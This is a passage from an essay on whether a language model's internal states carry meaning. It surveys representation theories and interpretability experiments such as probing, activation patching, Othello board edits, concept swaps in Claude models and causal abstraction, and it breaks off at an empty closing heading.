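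Training also gives equal credit to features that always occur together. Suppose one unit responds to cows and another to grass, and that cows and grass appear only together in the training pictures. The output is the sum of v₁h₁ and v₂h₂. The two units always have the same value, so their weights always receive the same change, and if the units match the target 90 per cent of the time, each weight settles at 0.4. If the network is later shown a cow on a beach, the units have opposite values and the output is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The training does not settle whether the network had been tracking cows or pastures. If a single unit responded to both, the two candidate contents would not even belong to separate units. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make the same point using what Fodor called the "disjunction problem", which Dretske's account faced over birds that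 avoid viceroys as well as monarchs.

Other correlations are by-products. A heart makes a thumping sound that is useful to doctors, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Similarly, h might agree with y 90 per cent of the time and also agree 70 per cent of the time with a feature z that has no bearing on the target. A researcher could then read z from the activation with 70 per cent accuracy, although v would still have been 0.8 without that correlation. By-products are easier to deal with than the case of cows and grass, because an experimenter can retrain the network without the correlation with z and see that the weight does not change.

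Some correlations arise by chance. If h is a coin toss and the training consists of ten examples used over and over, h has an 11 in 1,024 chance of agreeing with y on at least nine of them, and v will then settle at 0.8 or more. Among a thousand such units, about eleven would reach that level. Hofmann and Schulte argued that an animal's wiring depends on what actually occurred together, and the same is true of these units. Landau and Keren report a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that chance correlations between activations and target properties become more numerous as models grow. They add that many reported similarities between the internal states of different models disappeared once Gröger's team corrected for this.

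Landau and Keren conclude that a state's content depends on its function, above all on what later parts of the system do with it. Function can exclude the by-products, since the rest of the network does nothing with them. But it does not separate cows from grass, because the later layers processed them the same way too.

### What the raters reward

Coelho Mollo and Millière (revised 2025, journal publication 2026) give the most developed account of how a language model's activations could be about the world. They set two conditions, drawn from theories of representation like Dretske's and Shea's. A state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain, and a selection process must have given it the function of carrying that information.

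The first condition is easy to meet. People write about milk because of their dealings with milk, and engineers train models on what people write. Rhee traces the chain from things in the world through human practice, language, training data, weights and activations to outputs. Most people likewise know of enriched uranium only through what others have said or written. But such causal chains are very common, so Coelho Mollo and Millière need the second condition.

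To satisfy it they appeal mainly to the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more probable. If the raters prefer true answers, training keeps internal states that help to produce true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world and not just on patterns in text. They also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can be enough in narrow domains. There are far more descriptions of situations than situations, so a network saves a great deal of capacity by tracking the situation. Their main evidence is a network trained only on moves from the board game Othello, whose activations encode the state of the board.

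A critic can object that the raters reward what they *think* is true. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, a reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Cojocariu (2023) contrasts a language model with a frog. A frog whose fly detector misfires goes hungry whatever anybody thinks, while a model depends on its raters for its connection with the world.

In the toy case, suppose the raters are right nine times out of ten, and the network has one unit that always matches the truth and another that always matches the raters' verdict. Gradient descent minimizes the loss by giving the second unit a weight of 1 and the first a weight of 0. Training has then selected for the raters' opinion, and the unit that tracks the truth has no influence. If the raters instead make their mistakes at random, no unit can predict their verdicts better than the one that tracks the truth, and its weight settles at 0.8. So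 rating can select for truth, provided the raters' mistakes do not follow a pattern that the network can learn. This condition seems more likely to hold for arithmetic than for politics or medicine.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if such a marginal stage of training determined whether a model has content, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that he confuses whether a system has content with how impressive its outputs are. They point out that simple organisms can have meaningful internal states, and that complex systems can produce impressive outputs without such states. Their reply meets the objection, but it makes content look less important as a cause, because if the quality of a model's answers is separate from whether they have meaning, the meaning does not account for the quality.

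### Identical networks with different histories

The argument from duplicates involves an imagined physical copy of a person. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the equivalent for a language model, which they call Swamp LLM. Engineers give a new model random weights, and by coincidence they exactly match those of a fully trained one. This is extremely unlikely, since a model with 10¹¹ weights of 16 bits each has 1.6 trillion bits, and every one would have to match. A downloaded copy of a trained model is a different case, since it has its weights because the original had them. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the random model's states represent nothing, because nothing has selected them and there is no basis for calling some of its answers mistakes.

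They also consider a model trained only on text prediction that happens to end up with the same weights as one trained in both stages. On their view, the first model lacks whatever contents the second has because of the raters. But the two models assign the same probabilities to every possible continuation of every prompt, so the difference in content does not affect anything they do.

This is the case of Ana and Twin-Ana again, and Dretske's account suggests the same answer, that the trained model owes its useful weights to selection and the random one to luck. The selected states do "causally influence the generation of linguistic outputs", as Coelho Mollo and Millière say, but the random model's states influence its outputs in exactly the same way. On their account, then, content figures in the history of the weights but has no further role when the model runs. They add that even brief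 further training would start to give the random model's states content. If that training changed the weights only slightly, the model's answers would be almost the same before and after its states gained content.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) avoids these results by leaving out training history. It proposes that a model's states get their functions from what people design, deploy or use the model to do. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering factual questions is its function, even if it was trained only to predict text. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to this, even if nobody knows about the component. For example, Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted durable concrete, so on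 this view the minerals had the function of forming those plates. Two identical models that people use in the same way therefore have states with the same contents, whatever their training histories.

The proposal fits what researchers usually want to know, which is how a model's parts contribute to the tasks people now give it, but it does less to make content a cause. People may start using a model for a task long after its training has ended, and a function that begins then cannot explain why the weights have their values. At most it helps explain why the model is still running, since companies tend to withdraw models that perform badly. If a chatbot's owners switched it from answering questions to writing fiction, its parts would have new functions, and perhaps new contents, but it would respond to any given prompt exactly as before.

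## 2021 to 2026: experiments that alter a network's internal states

If a state's content depends on what later parts of the network do with it, as Landau and Keren hold, an experimenter has to change the state and see whether the output changes to test for that content. For years most researchers used an easier method, training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some feature of the input from the network's activations. They took an accurate probe as a sign that the network represented the feature.

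An accurate probe shows only that the information is present, as it was for the by-product z in the toy network. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) describes two similar findings about real networks. Hewitt and Liang showed in 2019 that a probe can beat chance even when it learns to predict random labels with no linguistic meaning. Ravichander and colleagues then found that networks encode linguistic properties that their task does not require.

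### Removing a feature

Elazar and colleagues, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2021, tested whether a network uses a feature by deleting it. Their network was BERT, a language model from Google that predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. They worked as follows:

1. Train a simple probe to predict a property, such as each word's part of speech, from the activations. The probe scores an activation by its position along certain directions.
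2. Subtract from every activation whatever lies along those directions.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does appreciably better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Let the network predict words from the edited activations, and see how far its accuracy falls.

For a single direction w of length 1, step 2 replaces the activation h with

h′ = h − (w · h)w

If h is (5, 0) and w is (0.6, 0.8), then w · h is 3, and h′ is (5, 0) − (1.8, 2.4) = (3.2, −2.4). The component of h′ along w is 0, so a probe along w detects nothing.

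Deleting any directions may do damage, so the experimenters also deleted the same number of random ones for comparison. BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
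| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could tell where phrases started 85 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for guessing, but removing that information did not reduce the network's accuracy. Removing part-of-speech information clearly did reduce it. As a further check, Elazar and colleagues gave the network the deleted labels back and retrained its final step. For parts of speech, accuracy recovered completely, which suggests that they had deleted little else that the network needed.

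"Amnesic Probing" also concluded that BERT uses grammatical relations, but on weaker evidence. The experiment removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, leaving only 30, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage.

The result about phrases also depends on the task. BERT normally learns by predicting hidden words. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, removing the information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5. They point out that the network may also use the information in an earlier layer.

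### Copying a state from one run to another

Deletion shows that a network needs some information, but not what it would do with different information. To find that out, researchers use activation patching, which replaces a state with one that the same network computed for another input. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two landmarks:

1. Run the network on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. It answers "Paris".
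2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in". It answers "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and one word with the saved activation from the Eiffel Tower run.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved from Rome towards Paris.

Researchers then repeat steps 3 and 4 for other layers and words. The patch is an intervention in Woodward's sense if it changes the output only through the copied state.

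A language model calculates its probabilities for the next word from scores called logits. Let D be the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Then

share restored = (D with the patch − D for the Colosseum) / (D for the Eiffel Tower − D for the Colosseum)

With some invented scores:

| Run | Paris | Rome | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Colosseum | 6 | 11 | −5 |
| Colosseum with the patch | 10 | 7 | 3 |

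The share restored is (3 + 5) / (5 + 5), or 80 per cent. Suppose instead the patch damages the network so that it gives both cities a score of 5. D is then 0 and the formula gives 50 per cent, although the patch has done nothing to favour Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn about this error and advise checking the score of each answer separately.

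They also stress that a patch can only reveal states that process the difference between the two prompts. A successful patch between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" shows where the network handles the landmark, while one between "The Colosseum is in" and the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows where it handles the language.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying a state from the run that gives the right answer into one that gives the wrong answer tests whether the state is enough to restore the right answer, while copying the other way tests whether the network needs the state. The two tests can disagree. Suppose a component C is an AND gate whose inputs, A and B, are both high in the good run and low in the bad one. Raising A alone in the bad run does nothing, because B is still low, but lowering A alone in the good run switches C off. If C is an OR gate, raising A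 alone switches it on, but lowering A alone has no effect, because B is still high.

Networks contain something like OR gates, so when an experimenter disables one component, another sometimes takes over its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss, which made the disabled component seem less than a third as important as it was. LePore and Loewer's condition faces the same difficulty in the case where Ana would have gone to the kitchen for her phone if she had not gone for milk.

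An experimenter therefore needs several controls. Patching other layers and words shows whether the effect depends on that particular state, and adding a random direction of the same size shows whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. Tests on unrelated tasks show whether the edit has damaged the network in general. *PatchBench* (2026) focuses on such damage. It takes 50 prompts on which each of four open models had failed, applies four editing methods, and scores the edited models on neighbouring prompts and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Even with these controls, a patch may produce a combination of activations that no real input would produce, which could make the result misleading.

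### Editing an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 grid, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them to his own colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network to continue lists of moves. Its training data was 20 million games of random legal moves, without the board or the rules. After training, its top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. They also trained a version on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was 0.02 per cent on games it could not have memorised.

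They found that a two-layer probe could read the contents of a square from the activations with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent, whereas the same kind of probe on an untrained network was wrong about 26 per cent of the time. They then tested whether the network used this inner board:

1. Choose a position and one disc to flip, say from white to black.
2. Adjust the activations little by little until the probe reads that disc as black, and do the same in each later layer.
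3. Let the network finish, and take as many of its top predictions as there are legal moves on the altered board.
4. Count the illegal moves among them and the legal moves it missed.

Over 1,000 positions, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors when its predictions were compared with the legal moves on the altered board. The unedited network averaged 2.68, since its predictions suited the original board. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the altered board, the averages were 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it. The edit was not compared with a random one, but a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce the correct list of moves for the altered board.

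Simple probes, which look for one direction per answer, got only about 75 per cent of squares right in 2022 when trained to tell whether each disc on the Othello board was black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reported that accuracy rose to as much as 99.6 per cent when probes instead distinguished the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. Adding a fixed vector to the activations in each layer flipped a disc in the network's internal board. The network's predicted legal moves then averaged 0.10 errors when checked against the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Adding a vector for "empty" erased a disc and reduced the average from 2.73 errors to 0.02.

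After such an edit, the network's internal representation of the board no longer matches the game, and its predictions fit the represented board, much as Ana acts on her belief even when it is false.

The inner board does not account for everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completed the board. They suggest it may use a simpler method once most squares are full. But edits to the board still worked in 1,000 late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use more than one method at once.

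Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2. They decoded the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy and found that the models had learned similar features of it. This supports the claim that such networks encode the board, but it does not show that they use it, which the editing experiments were designed to test.

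### From Dallas to Austin

A network trained only on Othello moves has little else to represent. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for an intermediate step in how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general-purpose model made by their employer, Anthropic, answers a question. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". It might have learned to go straight from Dallas to Austin, much as Block's table stores a reply to each sentence, or it might first work out that the state is Texas.

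"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They analysed the model's activations into "features", each of which tends to be active when the text concerns a recognisable subject. Features for Texas were active before the model answered "Austin", although the prompt doesn't mention Texas. When the researchers replaced those features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

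The prompt was still about Dallas, so only the intermediate step had changed. A model that had memorised the pair "Dallas" and "Austin" would have had no Texas step to replace. But *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* presents this as an introductory example, and a single example cannot show how often models reason this way.

*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* followed up with two sets of features for questions about capitals. Its author scored them on two measures of how much of the computation the features account for, where 1 would be complete. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.83, so part of the computation remained unexplained. Swapping one place for another also suggested that early and late layers differ in what carries over to new cases.

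### Spiders, ants and a language nobody names

In July 2026 Anthropic published a much larger set of swaps in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues. They wanted to find the states that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the words the model produces then or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. This gave them one direction for every word in the model's vocabulary.

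They could then exchange one concept for another. Suppose that an activation has an amount a of the "spider" direction and an amount b of the "ant" direction. The swap exchanges the two amounts and leaves everything else alone:

h′ = h + (a − b)(ant − spider)

If a is 4 and b is 1, the experimenter adds 3 of "ant" and takes away 3 of "spider".

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The direction for "spider" is strong in the model's middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with another animal's direction changes the answer to 6. Across 50 such prompts, each concept's direction was replaced with that of a randomly chosen concept from the same category. The answer that suited the replacement became the model's top-ranked answer in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent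 with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The "spider" direction might contain some of the "8" direction, in which case the swap would alter the answer directly. To check, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers themselves and compared where in the network the two kinds of swap took effect. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

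Because they had defined their directions by the effects on words, it is no great surprise that swapping them changes what the model says. So they also built a representation of each intermediate concept by another method, averaging the activations over many prompts that implied it. They divided this into a part made up of the word directions, which held only about 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and a remainder. On 90 prompts they found:

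| What they swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The part made up of word directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, while holding the word directions at their original values | 6% |

Most of the representation was therefore outside the word directions, but it had little effect on the answer except through them.

They also tested whether one state could serve several purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" in the same way changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and doubling the strength raised this to 101. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the word directions. Swaps of number words succeeded least often, either because the model handles small numbers in some other way or because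 its states for them do not line up with the directions for single words.

Another experiment separates decoding from use within one model. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language. With a Spanish passage, they could read "Spanish" from the activations whatever the task. But when they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the effect depended on what they had asked:

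- Asked which language it was, the model said French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo.
- Asked to continue the passage, it went on writing fluent Spanish.
- Asked whether the passage changed language partway through, it still noticed an inserted French sentence.

The pattern was similar across eight passages. The model must have had some information about the language when it continued the text, but the state the experimenters labelled "Spanish" made no difference to the continuation.

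A related test used line length. When asked how many characters a line contained, the model answered 46. After a swap that turned numbers in the forties into numbers in the sixties, it answered 65. When the model was asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed its answer from F to S. But when the model was continuing the text, the same swap did not change where it broke the line.

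Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions at each position over a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell nearly to zero, while scores on MMLU and sentiment classification hardly changed. With these directions removed, the model did much better on mathematical problems when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately, presumably because the written steps replaced the internal ones.

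Anthropic's researchers ran these experiments on the company's own models, whose weights are not public. Other researchers can look for similar effects in some open models, whose word directions are on the Neuronpedia website.

### Electrodes in monkeys

Neuroscientists had long before faced the problem of telling whether a brain uses the information that researchers can decode from it. Chang and Tsao could reconstruct a face from the activity of a monkey's cells, but that alone doesn't show that the monkey uses those cells to recognise anyone.

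In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome published an experiment that altered the activity of brain cells. Monkeys watched a cloud of dots, some of which moved together while the rest flickered at random, and looked towards one of two targets to report which way the dots were moving. They got a drink for a correct answer. Cells in the visual area MT, also called V5, fire more for one direction of motion than for the opposite one, and neighbouring cells tend to prefer the same direction. The experimenters recorded from a small cluster to find its preferred direction, then passed a weak current through the same spot while the dots were moving. The monkeys reported that direction more often. *Playing the electric light orchestra* explains that the method combined recordings, real images and a measurement of the current's effect on judgement.

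As in the Othello experiments, the researchers first found what a state correlated with, then used this to predict how changing the state would affect behaviour. They also used a similar control, comparing trials with and without the change. But a current excites every cell near the electrode, whereas a patch can set each number in a network exactly. A current might also make the monkey favour one eye movement whatever it sees.

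Later experiments on related questions tested in more detail what a group of cells contributes. *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* reports stimulation at 102 sites in three monkeys. The effect on judgements of direction depended on how sharply the cells at a site were tuned to depth, and the experimenters ran control analyses to rule out trivial explanations. *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* used a rotating cylinder of dots, whose direction of rotation depends on which dots are in front. If the brain did not use the cells' joint response to motion and depth, a current should not have systematically affected which way the monkeys saw the cylinder turn.

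*Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex* comes closest to the swap of France for China. The experimenters stimulated cells in a nearby area on a random half of the trials. One site preferred both clockwise rotation and rightward movement. Current there made the monkey choose "clockwise" more often when it was judging rotation, and "rightward" more often when it was judging sideways movement. A fixed tendency to make one response would not easily explain both results, because the current's effect depended on which judgment the monkey was making.

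## 2023 to 2026: what the experiments show about content

When researchers replaced the "spider" direction inside a language model with another animal's, the model's answer about the number of legs changed as expected from the label. The researchers changed activations, which are vehicles of content, but did not change what any state stood for. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, says explicitly that information "plays no causal role" and that an intervention changes the physical state of the processor.

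A result like this might support any of three claims:

1. The model uses the state, so changing the state changes the answer.
2. The model uses the state as a stand-in for spiders, so what it does with the state suits spiders whatever the question is.
3. The state has its effect because it stands for spiders.

A single careful swap of one internal state for another can establish that the model uses the state. To show that the state stands in for what its label names, researchers need varied effects that all fit the label, as when swapping the state for France with the one for China changed the model's answers to several different questions. The effects fit the label less well in an experiment Yetman describes, in which researchers held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its original value. The model then mentioned the bridge where it otherwise would not have, as the label predicts,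 but it also identified itself as the bridge, which the label hardly predicts.

The hardest claim to support is that a state has its effects because of what it stands for. Every intervention on activations changes the vehicle, so the vehicle alone might account for any effect.

### Harding's criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, set out criteria for testing claims about what parts of a language model represent. A pattern of activations represents some property of the input, such as whether a noun is singular, if:

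- the pattern carries information about the property,
- the system uses that information to perform its task, and
- an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Supporters of quite different theories of content could accept these conditions, which Harding does not offer as a complete definition. The paper's main contribution is a way to test them.

A probe that succeeds on new examples shows that the information is present. Testing whether the model uses it is harder, because nobody knows how the later layers decode it, and they may not decode it the way any one probe does. Harding therefore counts an edit as removing the information only if it raises the uncertainty of every successful and plausible probe. If an edit lowers the probability a probe gives to a noun being singular from 99 per cent to 50 per cent, the probe's uncertainty rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit.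 The edit must also leave probes for other properties nearly unchanged, since one vehicle can carry several contents.

The output must then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model reads "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If removing the information about grammatical number makes the two equally likely, the model was using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, the edit has changed something about tense.

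Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a hypothetical case in which the model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. An experimenter can shift the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the model then accepts the sentence, the original state misrepresented the word.

Yetman rejects the requirement about misrepresentation. A driver who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, although the map is accurate. Another driver can do well with a map that is right only about the highways, as long as she stays on them. So accuracy alone does not explain success or failure. Yetman instead proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for representation: a state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables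 robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

The maps show that success depends on how a system uses a representation as well as on its accuracy. They do not show that a state could represent something without being able to misrepresent it, and the map with the wrong streets does misrepresent them. Harding's criterion requires only that error be possible. Without that requirement, it is hard to say how a state that represents spiders differs from one that merely correlates with them.

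Yetman and Harding agree that researchers have to look inside the system. Yetman imagines Maha, who drives from work to her children's school by a route she has never taken. Her arrival does not show whether she has a map in her head, tried every street, or has a habit of turning right that happens to get her there. Yetman concludes from the decoding and editing experiments that the network trained on Othello moves has representations of the board, but takes no position on what determines the content of such states, or on whether language models represent the world or only features of text.

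### A network that compares pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what it takes for a network or a brain to carry out a particular computation. Their main example is a psychology task in which someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, is also the relation within the second. The answer is yes for two diamonds and two smiling faces, and also for a diamond with a square and a smiling face with a frowning one. It is no for two diamonds and a smiling face with a frowning one. Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

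A simple algorithm for the task has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the items in the first pair match and 0 if they don't, and B₂ is defined the same way for the second pair. The answer is yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

Geiger and colleagues hold that a network carries out an algorithm when the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it, meaning that interventions on the two have matching results. Write L for the detailed model of the network and H for the algorithm. For every intervention i on L that has a counterpart ω(i) on H,

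τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here "Run" gives the values of all the variables, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. Intervening on the network, running it, and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm.

They build a small network that meets this condition. Each object has the code 0 or 1, and x₁ to x₄ are the codes of the four objects. The first layer has four units:

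u₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), u₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), u₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), u₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Let d₁ be u₁ + u₂ and d₂ be u₃ + u₄, so that each measures how far apart the objects in a pair are. The rest of the network computes

y = max(0, |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂))

and an output of 0 means yes. (The 0.99 has to be subtracted for the answers to come out right.)

| First pair | Second pair | d₁ | d₂ | y | Answer |
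|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

In the translation, B₁ is 1 when u₁ and u₂ are equal, and B₂ is 1 when u₃ and u₄ are equal. One test of the translation starts with a run of the network on the codes 0, 0, 1, 1, where all four units are at 0 and the answer is yes. Replacing the values of u₁ and u₂ with 0 and 1, their values in a run on 0, 1, 1, 1, raises the output to 0.01, which means no. Changing B₁ from 1 to 0 in the algorithm, with B₂ still at 1, also changes the answer to no.

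This involves the same choice of level as the exclusion debate. A mismatch can appear in the units as (1, 0) or (0, 1), and both lead to the same answers. The mismatch therefore passes a test of proportionality that neither pair passes.

Trained networks rarely have separate groups of units that match the variables this neatly. Geiger and other colleagues had earlier trained a network on this task and found no such groups for B₁ and B₂. They did find a match after rotating the space of activations in a layer, that is, measuring each activation along tilted axes. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore allow the network's variables to be translated before they are grouped. A translation is any one-to-one redescription of the variables from some permitted class.

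### Content from a causal role

Geiger and colleagues use the algorithm to say what the intermediate states represent. They assume that the inputs and outputs already have contents, such as facial expressions for x₃ and x₄. B₂'s place in the algorithm then makes it represent whether the two expressions are the same. B₂ carries that information, the answer depends on it, and it can be wrong, since an experimenter can set it to 0 when both faces are smiling. The network's units u₃ and u₄ together inherit this content.

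The experiment shows that a property more abstract than the exact activations is causally relevant. That property is whether u₃ equals u₄, and it is syntactic because it can be described without mentioning faces or any other meaning. If representing sameness just means playing this causal role, then the experiment shows that content matters, but "it answered yes because it represented sameness" becomes partly true by definition, like the claim that a sleep-inducing pill causes sleep. If the content also includes being about faces, that part comes from the assumption about the inputs, and changing the assumption would not change any activation.

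Whether the network can be in error also depends on how we describe it. Suppose users start giving objects other codes, and the first pair is 0 and 200 and the second 0 and 1. The objects in each pair differ, so the answer should be yes. But |200 − 1| − 0.99 × 201 is 0.01, so the network answers no. A more complicated algorithm treats two mismatches as alike unless one is more than 199 times the size of the other. This algorithm describes the network perfectly, and under that description the network has made no mistake. Geiger and colleagues recognise the general problem. To call the answer an error, we need a reason to prefer the simpler but less accurate algorithm. One reason could be that a larger system treats the answer as an error and corrects it, or that simpler algorithms tend to predict better.

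### Mappings that do the work themselves

The class of permitted translations turns out to matter a great deal. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any one-to-one mapping is allowed within each layer, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
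2. Every layer has a different activation for each input.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, such a mapping can identify the input from the activation, compute what the algorithm would output after the intervention, and select an activation that produces that output. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each output, because the mapping supplies the algorithm.

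Geiger and colleagues illustrate the worry with a circuit that has two inner parts. D₁ registers whether the first pair of inputs match, but nothing uses it. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. One can still recover B₂, because the second pair match exactly when D₁ and D₂ have the same value. But to "set B₁" in this circuit, an experimenter has to fix D₁ and also replace the rule that D₂ follows. Few people would say that the circuit compares each pair and then compares the results.

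Sutter and colleagues also tested how far this happens in practice. They trained mappings of increasing complexity and measured how often the network's answer after an intervention matched the algorithm's prediction. On the task with pairs, using a three-layer network, the match rate for linear mappings such as rotations fell sharply in the third layer. With flexible non-linear mappings it was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80 per cent even when the network had random, untrained weights. For one of the three algorithms they tried, the rate stayed at about 50 per cent under every mapping, which they attributed to the limited capacity of their mappings.

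They then tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the same order the second time or in reverse. Only the two largest models learned the task. Yet with a flexible mapping, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

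A flexible mapping can find a good match even in an untrained model, which does not represent who gets the mango, so such a match is no evidence that a model represents anything. This is less of a problem for experiments that move activations along fixed directions, such as the swaps of countries and animals, because those mappings are simple. But the restriction to simple mappings needs a justification, because networks do not have to store information along straight lines. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols by storing each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude. They know of no large pretrained language model with a comparable non-linear variable.

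They accept the theorem and hold that, in a minimal sense, any such network does implement the algorithm, since the mapping gives an experimenter control over the network in principle. But the mapping may not provide a good explanation, which should predict what the system will do in untried cases. If a child who can compare shapes and faces is really comparing relations, she should also succeed with shapes and arrows, provided she can tell up from down. A mapping that fitted only her past answers would not predict her answers with arrows.

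Sutter and colleagues found this kind of failure. When they trained a flexible mapping on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, the match was poor. Geiger and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Huang and others, which found that variables located by linear methods help to predict how well a model will do on variants of a task, such as when a question about prices uses Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. This is a reason to believe that some states are stand-ins. It is close to Dennett's reason for believing in patterns, and like his, it leaves open whether what a state stands for makes any causal difference.

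### Pathways the network does not normally use

Even a simple mapping can mislead. Suppose that a layer's activation consists of two numbers, p and q. On real text, p is 1 when the text is about spiders and −1 when it is about ants, but no later layer reads p. The later layers do read q, and would answer 8 if it rose to 1, but on real text q is always 0. (Some other part of the network normally supplies the answer.)

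An experimenter looks for a direction that encodes the animal and affects the answer, and finds the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). The spider activation (1, 0) has a component of 0.71 along this direction, and the ant activation (−1, 0) has a component of −0.71. Replacing the ant's component with the spider's adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or about (1, 1), to the ant activation. The result is (0, 1), and the model answers 8. The swap changes the answer as the label predicts, but it does so by raising q, which plays no part in how the model normally answers.

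Makelov and others warned in 2023 that interventions can create "interpretability illusions" by activating pathways that a network does not normally use. Wu and others published a reply in 2024, which Sutter and colleagues cite among the counterarguments to recent criticisms of causal abstraction. Researchers can check a particular case by testing whether the edited activation resembles any that real inputs produce. In the example it doesn't, because q is never 1. They can also copy p and q separately, which would show that p has no effect and that q never differs between the two runs. Without these checks, a successful swap shows that a state can change the answer, but it doesn't even show that the model uses that state.

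### What a causal role leaves open

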